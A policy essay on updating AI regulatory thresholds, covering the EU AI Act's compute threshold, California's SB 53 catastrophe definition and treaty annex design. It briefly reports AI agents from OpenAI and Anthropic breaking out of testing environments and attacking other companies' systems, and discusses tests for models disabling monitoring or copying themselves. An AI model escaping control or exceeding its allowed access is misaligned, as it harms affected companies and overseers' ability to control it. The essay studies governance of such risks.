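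Only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of a subject, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final ruling on which elements are essential. Its leading judgment on this, *Parliament v Council* (2012), concerned rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. The Council had adopted the rules as a supplement to the law on border checks, without the full legislative procedure. The rules let guards stop and search ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU.

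The Court annulled the rules. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires weighing conflicting interests and so making political choices that belong to the legislature. It added that these powers interfered so much with people's fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved. Whether a provision is essential must be decided on objective factors that judges can review, not on the lawmakers' opinion alone. The case arose under an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same test to delegated acts.

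Under this test, changing the number that triggers a duty to run safety tests looks non-essential, but using that number to ban training probably would not. A ban requires a trade-off between companies' freedom to do business and public safety that legislators did not make in the original law.

Courts can also annul technical rules. In 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners that required manufacturers to test the machines with an empty dust container. Dyson sued, arguing that the underlying law required labels to show energy consumption "during use", when the container fills up. The EU's General Court agreed and annulled the act in November 2018. A rule for counting training compute could be annulled for the same reason if it departed too far from what the law was meant to measure.

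### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". These developers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Under the current text of *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

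Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The clause lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. It does not limit the direction or size of a change. If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^30 floating-point operations, no model would meet it for years, and a court might well treat that as a political choice for the legislature.

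The threshold is in one of the Act's articles, and the Commission can change it because the Act gives it that power. With a similar clause, drafters of an AI treaty could keep a number next to the definition it belongs to, as the draft on If Anyone Builds It does with its 16-chip limit, without making the number hard to update.

Other clauses delegate further changes, while some remain with the legislature.

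| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| A new figure for the compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act |
| Detailed methods for measuring and documenting training compute | Commission, by delegated act |
| A new high-risk use in an area that the Act already lists, such as employment | Commission, by delegated act |
| A new area of high-risk uses | Parliament and Council |
| A new prohibited practice | Parliament and Council |

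The division resembles the one between adjustments and amendments in the Montreal Protocol, except that the European Commission can also add entries to a list if they fall under an existing heading.

Article 97 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from 1 August 2024. This power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. Either body can revoke the power earlier. Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both say they won't object.

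A revision could therefore be quick. If the Commission had started in mid-September 2025 and spent three months drafting and consulting, a new threshold would have been in force by mid-March 2026, or by mid-June if Parliament or the Council had asked for more time. By comparison, an amendment under MARPOL's tacit acceptance procedure takes at least 16 months to enter into force after adoption, not counting the time spent drafting it.

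### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the rules. It did not change the 10^25 threshold or Article 51(3). According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the law mainly postpones the deadlines for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July.

The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission could not have added this prohibition by delegated act, because it required deciding how far a developer is responsible for foreseeable misuse and what safeguards are enough. The Court reserves choices of this kind for the legislature.

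It also gave the Commission a new delegated power to lift duties in the AI Act that overlap with other product safety laws, where those laws protect people at least as well. These laws already cover some products that contain AI, such as machines. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission must adopt these delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council set no such date for the compute threshold, which the Commission still has to change only "when necessary".

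The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so the ordinary legislative procedure took less than eight months. The Commission did not set a new threshold by delegated act in that period, although that procedure is supposed to be faster.

### A threshold from 2023

Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. For most of that year, the most capable publicly available model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was therefore about half the compute of the leading model, and very few other models exceeded it.

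Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, and another 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. The largest model on it, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

Even this count is rough, since Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and rates ten as speculative. Where developers publish too little, it often infers the compute from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model with an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission has better information because developers must notify it, but it depends on what they declare. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asked for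 the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute.

Calls for a new threshold began before most of the Act's duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision, as well as a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states about an update on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter out of the wider simplification of EU digital rules, presumably because it could change the threshold on its own.

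Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 9 April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had still not committed to an update seven months after the planned briefing. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. In September, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the threshold needed to be reviewed because hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

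The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026, and Uuk's account of the member states' AI Board meeting on 18 November does not mention one. The Commission has been enforcing the Act instead. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August and that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of these requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents.

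### Why the power has gone unused

As far as is known, the Commission has not publicly explained the delay, but several reasons are plausible. The phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to its judgement. An outdated threshold also matters less when the Commission can classify a model below it individually. In 2026 there was also a political reason to wait. The public was asking for more safety duties after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a higher threshold would have released developers from existing ones.

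The EU's fixed threshold becomes more cautious over time because it covers more models as they grow. Developers then have to file extra reports and officials have to read them, but nobody has to update the threshold urgently to prevent harm.

A fixed deadline would help, though an earlier case suggests it is not enough. A 2012 law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect repellents) required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date and said it first had to assess the economic impact. Sweden took it to court. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court held that the Commission had broken a clear obligation and that nothing in the law made the deadline depend on such an assessment. The criteria still did not apply until June 2018, four and a half years after the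 deadline.

Sweden won its case because the law set a deadline. A government that sued over the AI Act's threshold would instead have to convince the judges that a revision had become "necessary", and the Commission could reply that experts disagree about the threshold's purpose.

### Which way the number should move

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's research service, recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The study does not represent the Commission's position. The higher threshold is meant to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since the regulator can examine only a limited number thoroughly.

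The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the 10^25 FLOP threshold would have to rise 64- to 125-fold in three years to keep its 2023 position relative to the largest models, reaching between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. The study's recommended threshold of 10^26 is well below this range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The recommended threshold would therefore have missed the study's target within two years.

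Erben and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if a regulator wants to cover every model above a certain level of ability. Society's growing ability to cope with a capability and the regulator's limited staff are both reasons to raise it.

The EU can justify a rising threshold because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Last year's leading model can therefore stop counting as high-impact without having become any safer. This would be a poor definition for a treaty on catastrophic risks, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after ten better models have appeared, unless defences have improved. The EU's threshold and a treaty's could thus both be out of date and need changes in opposite directions.

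Forecasts offer little help in choosing a threshold ahead of time. The study's range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 is 25 to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. A regulator staffed for 25 models would be overwhelmed if the number fell in the upper part of either range.

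Erben and colleagues also describe how compute could stop being a useful measure. Developers might keep reusing the same base models and improve them with further training that takes little compute, so that capabilities rise while total compute hardly changes. No threshold would then work, because one low enough to cover the improved models would also cover many harmless ones. They saw no sign of this in 2025, though they noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20 per cent of one model's compute for training after the main phase.

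### A formula, fixed reviews or continuous assessment

The study compares three ways of keeping the threshold current. One is a formula that could tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the models on Epoch AI's list have estimates at least that high and eight have no numerical estimate, so the formula would have covered between six and 14 of them, close to the study's target.

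A formula is attractive after the events of 2025 and 2026 because nobody has to make a decision. But developers can't be sure what the threshold will be when their training ends, and the formula doesn't account for better algorithms. Companies could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. If xAI had revealed nothing about Grok-3, the largest estimate on the list would be 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and the threshold for every developer would be 1.5 × 10^25, a third of what it would be with Grok-3 included.

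This formula would also work poorly in a treaty that prohibited training runs above the threshold. If the formula used the largest run of the past year and developers complied, the limit would fall to a tenth of its previous value every year. If it used the largest run ever, the limit would never change again. A treaty would need a different formula, perhaps one tied to measured gains in efficiency, but Erben and colleagues warn that measuring those gains experimentally at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive.

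Fixed reviews once or twice a year would give industry and outside experts time to contribute. But according to the study, developers could plan around the calendar by starting a large training run just before an expected change, and could again disclose information selectively. A review every six months might also be too slow after a sudden breakthrough. To cover the six months between reviews, the regulator would have to set the threshold for models about twice as large as today's.

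Continuous assessment would leave the decision to a permanent expert body, which could act as soon as the evidence changed. The body would be expensive to staff, and developers might face new duties during a training run that takes two to six months. The study suggests reducing this disruption by publishing projections of future thresholds and setting minimum periods between changes. Its summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans towards continuous assessment. The two are compatible, since a permanent body could prepare the reviews and call an extra one in an emergency.

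The EU already has much of what continuous assessment requires. It has an AI Office with technical staff and a scientific panel, and in November 2026 the member states received a briefing on recent technical developments. None of this has yet led to a new threshold. Better information may improve a revision, but the EU's difficulty seems to be deciding to make one. A treaty could require its executive to publish a decision with reasons at every review, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged, so that the executive would at least have to defend inaction.

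### What a treaty could not borrow

Delegation in the EU depends on institutions that an AI treaty would not have. The Court of Justice can annul an act that exceeds the delegated powers and can find that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Without a court whose judgments the parties accept, the treaty's executive would in practice decide for itself which elements were non-essential. Governments would foresee this and delegate less. They could partly compensate by setting numerical limits that anyone can check, such as allowing the executive to change the compute threshold by no more than a factor of ten between two meetings of the parties.

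The European Parliament's right to object would be harder to replace in a treaty. It gives elected representatives from all member states a chance to stop a technical change that turns out to have political consequences. A treaty could give this right to a meeting of governments, but unless each government had a veto, an unelected executive could bind the United States or China against its will.

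The member states have also already pooled their powers. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, so a new threshold would bind developers in all 27 countries on the same day, without a lag like Canada's after the chemical weapons schedules changed. Member states accept unwelcome decisions partly because by leaving the EU they would lose the single market and much else, whereas a state that left an AI treaty would lose only what that treaty had given it.

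The EU's governments also gave up comparatively little when they delegated this threshold. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from a company based in the EU, the French developer Mistral, and most of the others are American or Chinese. The threshold triggers testing and reporting duties but does not require anyone to abandon a training run. France and Germany still pressed for a higher figure on behalf of their own companies. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be delegating power over their own leading companies. If the treaty limited training, the executive could stop those companies' largest projects by changing one figure.

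## Which parts of an AI catastrophe definition could sit in an annex

Governments would be more willing to let a committee or an executive change an AI annex if they could rely on a distinction between technical and substantive changes. A technical change improves how inspectors recognise the agreed danger without changing what that danger is, while a substantive change alters which danger the treaty covers or what states must do about it.

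Technical and political choices are hard to separate when a numerical threshold decides who is regulated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. A committee that chose the lower threshold for technical reasons would still regulate about twice as many models. Keeping a threshold fixed also changes who is regulated, because more models pass it over time, as has happened with the EU's. Governments care about such effects, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American state bills with rules elsewhere, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation.

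A change to a threshold should count as technical if the models it newly covers pose the danger that the parties agreed to control. The parties can apply this test only if they have written down what that danger is. A stricter test that treated every change in who is regulated as substantive would mean that no threshold could be technical.

### The definition in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, provides sample wording. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

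The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Summaries of the law often mention only deaths, but 51 serious injuries would be enough. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

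- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and those from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Without that exclusion, an AI incident could pass the $1 billion threshold just by frightening investors in one large company.

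A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, however much it could help someone build a weapon. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that additional legislation may then be needed.

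By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", the last of which requires annual revenue above $500 million. The Legislature decides whether to make any recommended changes. Law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", since more models will cross a fixed threshold over time. The public could comment until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

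The definition of catastrophic risk is not on the department's list, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion have no scheduled review. But that definition depends on the definition of a frontier model, so a new compute figure for frontier models would also change which risks count as catastrophic. An AI treaty could easily have the same flaw. The parties might protect the catastrophe definition from easy revision but inadvertently alter it by changing the compute threshold.

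In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 53 that let California's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. By September, the bill's drafters had removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. California's legislators would not let their own Attorney General change the scope of a disclosure law, which is a bad sign for delegating such changes to an international committee. But Scholefield and colleagues note that California's vetoed 2024 bill and President Biden's executive order on AI both delegated threshold revisions to officials.

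### A clause on two levels

A treaty could avoid California's flaw by defining the danger in an article, without mentioning compute, and listing the signs of danger in an annex. The following wording is an illustration adapted from SB 53, and no government has proposed it.

> *Article.* A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of an AI model will materially contribute, by any means, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each party shall ensure that developers notify and test every model that meets an indicator in the annex. Each party shall also investigate any other model it has reason to believe creates a catastrophic risk.
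>
> *Annex.* The indicators are (a) training with more than 10^26 operations, counted by the method in part 1, and (b) a score above the mark in part 2 on a listed capability test.

The words "by any means" replace SB 53's list of three kinds of conduct. Changing the article would require ratification, but the parties could change the annex through one of the fast-track procedures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers, contains a procedure for amending its articles, and its notes suggest adding a separate procedure for technical changes, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft would also require consensus in its executive council to relax a threshold, which makes the more dangerous kind of change harder.

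Whether this division works depends on how it handles particular changes. Six are worth testing, starting with the ones that look most technical.

### Correcting a counting rule

Annex revision is easiest to defend when it corrects a mistake in how to count FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises the lack of clarity in how people measure FLOP, but gives its own thresholds in operations per second, the unit for a computer's speed, instead of total operations. If an annex made the same mistake with a limit of 10^26, a developer would need about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach it, so the limit would apply to nobody. Correcting the unit would immediately bring every leading developer under the treaty, but it would still be a technical change because the parties never meant to regulate speed.

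Other supposed corrections deserve more suspicion. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Under SB 53 both count, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. If a treaty had the same rule, a party might propose counting only the original training run and call this a clarification. The model would then fall below the threshold but keep all its abilities, including any dangerous ones gained from the extra training.

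Drafters could guard against this by requiring every proposal to list the known models it would move across the threshold and give a reason for each. That would at least make it obvious when a proposal has no better reason than the convenience of those models' developers.

### Lowering a compute threshold tenfold

Lowering the training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP can be a technical change, a substantive one or a mixture. If training methods have become ten times as efficient since the parties chose 10^26, the new threshold corresponds to the same level of danger as the old one did. If they have become only three times as efficient, the gain justifies lowering the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^25. Lowering it to 10^25 would then cover weaker models than the parties agreed to control, and should require an amendment.

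Annex revision is therefore defensible up to the measured gain in efficiency. But the gain is hard to measure. If experts put it between threefold and twelvefold, a majority that wants a tenfold cut and a minority that wants a threefold cut can both claim to be following the evidence. The treaty could let a scientific panel set the range and the parties vote on a figure within it. Some of these choices would still be political, but the parties would have agreed to their limits in advance.

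The consequences of crossing the threshold also matter. Under the illustrative clause, a newly covered developer only has to notify its government and test its model. In a treaty that banned training above the threshold, lowering it by the same amount would look more like a change to what EU law calls an essential element.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) casts doubt on delegating such limits at all. It discusses chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing rules, and limits on how many chips without these mechanisms anyone may put together. It argues that states would have to renegotiate those limits continuously, because nothing could stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring a new limit. This is a serious enforcement problem, but it is not a reason to require ratification, since the same country could also ignore a ratified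 limit.

### Counting inference compute

Inference is the computation a model uses after training to answer a question or carry out a task. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime relies on training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. This is becoming a problem because a model can often do better with more computation per task, so one trained below the threshold might match one trained above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break the approach of regulating by training compute. The paper adds that many current techniques plateau, so an older model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not make good use of most of it.

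Total inference compute mostly measures how popular a model is, so including it would be more than a correction to the counting rule, though a committee might treat it as one. If each answer takes 10^15 operations, a chatbot that has given 100 billion answers has used 10^26 operations without becoming more capable. Popularity can be a good reason to regulate a product. The California expert report of June 2025 proposed the number of commercial users as one factor in setting thresholds, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. But a treaty on catastrophic risk would need a different measure, such as the inference compute spent on a single task.

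Counting inference would also place duties on different companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests making cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services track heavy inference by their customers. It acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone would have to learn what the computing was for. A state that had promised to supervise a handful of developers would have to make cloud companies monitor their customers. Because this changes the state's obligations, it should need an amendment.

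A narrower version could go in the annex. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP of pre-training as the main threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models that developers have trained further to benefit from heavy inference. The duty would still fall on developers and depend on how they trained the model. If experts could show that these models are as capable as those above the main threshold, adding the lower threshold would not change the danger that the treaty covers.

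### Replacing a saturated capability test

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Researchers who rank models then need a harder test, but a treaty may not, because its test only has to identify the models above a danger threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent and every leading model scores at least 95, the test still shows that all of them need supervision. If the committee switches to a harder test on which the same models score 30 per cent, but leaves the threshold at 80, the treaty will no longer require supervision for any of them.

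Replacing a test in the annex is defensible if the committee first runs the old and new tests on the same models and sets the new threshold so that models already covered stay covered. The committee should allow exceptions where better evidence shows that a model is harmless, since the old test may have been too crude.

The committee also has to specify how to run the test, because the procedure can determine the result. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games that have no instructions but that people can solve. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous abilities, but a test that did would have the same problem.

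The two sets came from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to a test. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9 per cent. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80 per cent on this test, Astra would have been regulated only if it was tested with the second harness.

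The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning switched off in OpenAI's preferred harness, 34 points above its best score in the standard one. TNW also admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8 per cent, even though the scores came from different harnesses.

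OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, which argued in effect that the official method understated what its model could do. A developer gains from the method that gives the highest score on a public leaderboard, but under a treaty that attached duties to high scores, it would gain from the method that gives the lowest and could defend that method as the neutral standard.

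ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A treaty on catastrophic risk needs the second kind of result, since a criminal or a careless company would use whatever features were available. The annex should therefore specify the strongest realistic setup, and changes to the harness should get the same scrutiny as changes to the mark.

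### Lowering the number of deaths

The number of deaths defines the danger, so revising it through an annex is not defensible. A committee can discover that a counting rule is wrong or that a test is too easy, but no experiment could show that a treaty on catastrophes should cover 20 casualties instead of 50. SB 53 supports this view. Its July 2025 draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, and the bill's drafters halved it by September without any new method of measuring catastrophes.

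Keeping this figure in the article causes few practical problems. Better algorithms do not make it obsolete, and an engineered epidemic or a collapse of the power grid would probably exceed either number. Lowering it would matter most for smaller incidents, which governments might prefer to handle themselves.

The property figure is slightly different because money loses value. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so an unadjusted figure would gradually extend the treaty to smaller disasters. Adjusting for inflation keeps the treaty applying to disasters of the same size, so the annex could name a price index and the article could refer to it. A committee that wanted to go below the adjusted figure would need an amendment.

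### Adding loss of human control

Loss of control is already one of SB 53's three kinds of conduct, but only where it could lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the law's incident-reporting rules, a developer must report a loss of control as such only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners wanted a lower bar so that developers would have to report such attacks, and that Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

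In November a panel of experts proposed wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. So even in one state, with recent incidents and a governor in favour, widening the category is up to the legislature.

Under the two-level clause, the answer depends on what the new category means. If a model evades control in a way that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, the article already covers it, because it applies to harm "by any means". The parties could add a test to the annex for whether a model tries to disable its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere, because the test would only be a new way to detect a danger they had already agreed on.

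But some governments may want to control models that escape supervision even when nobody can foresee mass harm. Their argument is good, because an escaped system could become dangerous in ways its developers did not predict. Loss of control is still a new danger under this definition, so adding it requires an amendment, much as adding a new chemical does under Article 2(10) of the Montreal Protocol. If negotiators already consider loss of control a catastrophe in itself, they should write it into the original article, since adding it later would take years.

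### A general definition and the uncertainty it brings

The article in the two-level clause is a general-purpose criterion like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an unlisted poison can still be a weapon. The strongest reason to include one is that developers can get round any list. *Beyond Training* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. The annex committee might learn of a fifth only after someone had used it. With a general definition, a government that discovers a model built that way has to investigate it at once, even before the annex is updated. States should also find new annex entries easier to accept, as they did with the chemical schedules.

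The objection is that nobody can be sure what a general definition requires. A developer can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but not whether the finished model will foreseeably contribute to 51 casualties. When California's Department of Technology reviews the scope of SB 53, it must consider whether people can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The general definition does badly on all three. Governments would face the same uncertainty as developers, since one government could accuse another of ignoring a catastrophic risk and neither could easily prove its case.

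The purpose of a chemical stockpile is easier to infer from its size. A state with tonnes of sarin cannot plausibly claim to need it for medical research, but no quantity reveals what a general-purpose model is for, and the same copy can help a student with homework and a terrorist with a weapon.

This objection is strong against a general ban but weaker against a general duty to investigate. Under the illustrative clause, a developer whose model meets no indicator has no duties until its government has reason to investigate the model, and a government breaks its promise only if it ignores such a reason. Penalties for developers could depend on the annex alone. SB 53 also has a rule worth copying, which exempts false statements about most matters it covers if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A similar rule in a treaty could protect a developer that had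 tested its model honestly and found nothing.

Developers would then know their duties fairly well, but a dangerous model that met no indicator could stay in use until somebody noticed the danger. If a single incident could cause the harm, an investigation might begin too late. States that found this unacceptable would have to ban catastrophic risks outright and accept that developers would be less certain of their duties.

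## How quickly an AI annex would have to change

The parties would depend on the annex to catch dangerous models before anyone notices the danger, but a compute threshold in it becomes a little more outdated every month. The rate at which training methods improve gives a rough idea of how long the parties could take to update it.

### How far a threshold drifts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold left unrevised for t years becomes too high by a factor of g^t. For example, if g is 3 and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a capability that needed 10^24 FLOP when the limit was set needs only about 3.3 × 10^23 a year later. A developer that trains at the limit then gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP the year before.

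Nobody knows g precisely. Ho and colleagues discussed estimates of 3 and 6 in December 2025, with wide uncertainty. The table applies both values to delays from earlier sections, and to the 30 days that an emergency change would last under a draft agreement discussed below.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Error if g = 3 | Error if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | US ratification of the Kigali Amendment | 729 | about 47,000 |
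| 20 months | Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules | 6 | 20 |
| 12 months | Legal minimum for a Montreal Protocol adjustment | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | EU delegated act, if nobody asks for more time | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | Life of an emergency change in a draft AI agreement | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Ratification is far too slow at either value. After six years at g = 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would let developers train a model that originally needed about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than any estimate on Epoch AI's list of the largest models.

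The formula can also show how long the parties have, given the error they can tolerate. If they can tolerate a factor of two, they have about seven and a half months at g = 3 and just over four and a half at g = 6. Of the binding procedures described so far, only the EU's delegated act could be that quick, and only if g is nearer 3. If they can tolerate a factor of ten, they have 25 months at g = 3 and 15 at g = 6, and the Montreal Protocol's procedure would usually be fast enough. The parties can create that margin by setting the treaty's first threshold ten times lower than the level they consider dangerous.

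When reviews follow a fixed schedule, the time between them adds to the delay. If reviews are annual and the procedure for changing a number takes another year, the number in force is based on two-year-old evidence by the time its replacement takes effect, and is off by a factor of 9 or 36.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table omits the time governments take to notice a problem and decide to act on it, which was ten years for the Novichok agents. The EU's threshold appears not to have changed since lawmakers agreed on it three years ago. If they had meant it to mark a fixed level of capability, it would now be off by a factor of 27 or 216.

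Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2. At g = 3, that equals nearly 22 months of ordinary progress. The parties cannot predict such a jump when they schedule reviews, and they might learn of it only after a developer has used the technique behind it.

A treaty might lower g. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states restrict both training above the compute threshold and research that would weaken it. If the restrictions cut g from 3 to 1.5, a delay of 20 months would leave the threshold off by a factor of 2 instead of 6. But a new training method may need only a few researchers and modest hardware, so violations would be hard to detect. And g could rise if AI systems took over more of the research. At g = 10, the same delay would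 leave the threshold off by a factor of 46.

Growth in computing power can instead be a reason to raise the threshold, as it is in the EU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of compute for the most advanced models at about six months. At that rate, a regulator that supervises only the leading models would have to raise its threshold about tenfold in 20 months, while one that ties the threshold to a fixed level of capability would have to lower it by a factor of 6 or 20. The parties have to decide which of these they want before a faster procedure can help. In a treaty that bans training above the threshold, growth in compute is no reason to raise it, because the ban exists to stop that growth.

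In *Part III* of their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), the chip mechanisms mentioned earlier, Aarne and Petrie (2025) are less worried about falling compute requirements. They argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who therefore stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. Regulators would then only need to follow the frontier as it moves.

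That is a reasonable argument for a treaty that licenses and supervises the largest training runs, if defences improve as fast as the means of attack. It is much weaker for a treaty that bans those runs. Under a ban, no law-abiding developer could build a more capable model to supply the defences, and anyone who secretly trained above the limit would have the strongest model in the world.

### The MIRI draft and its 30-day changes

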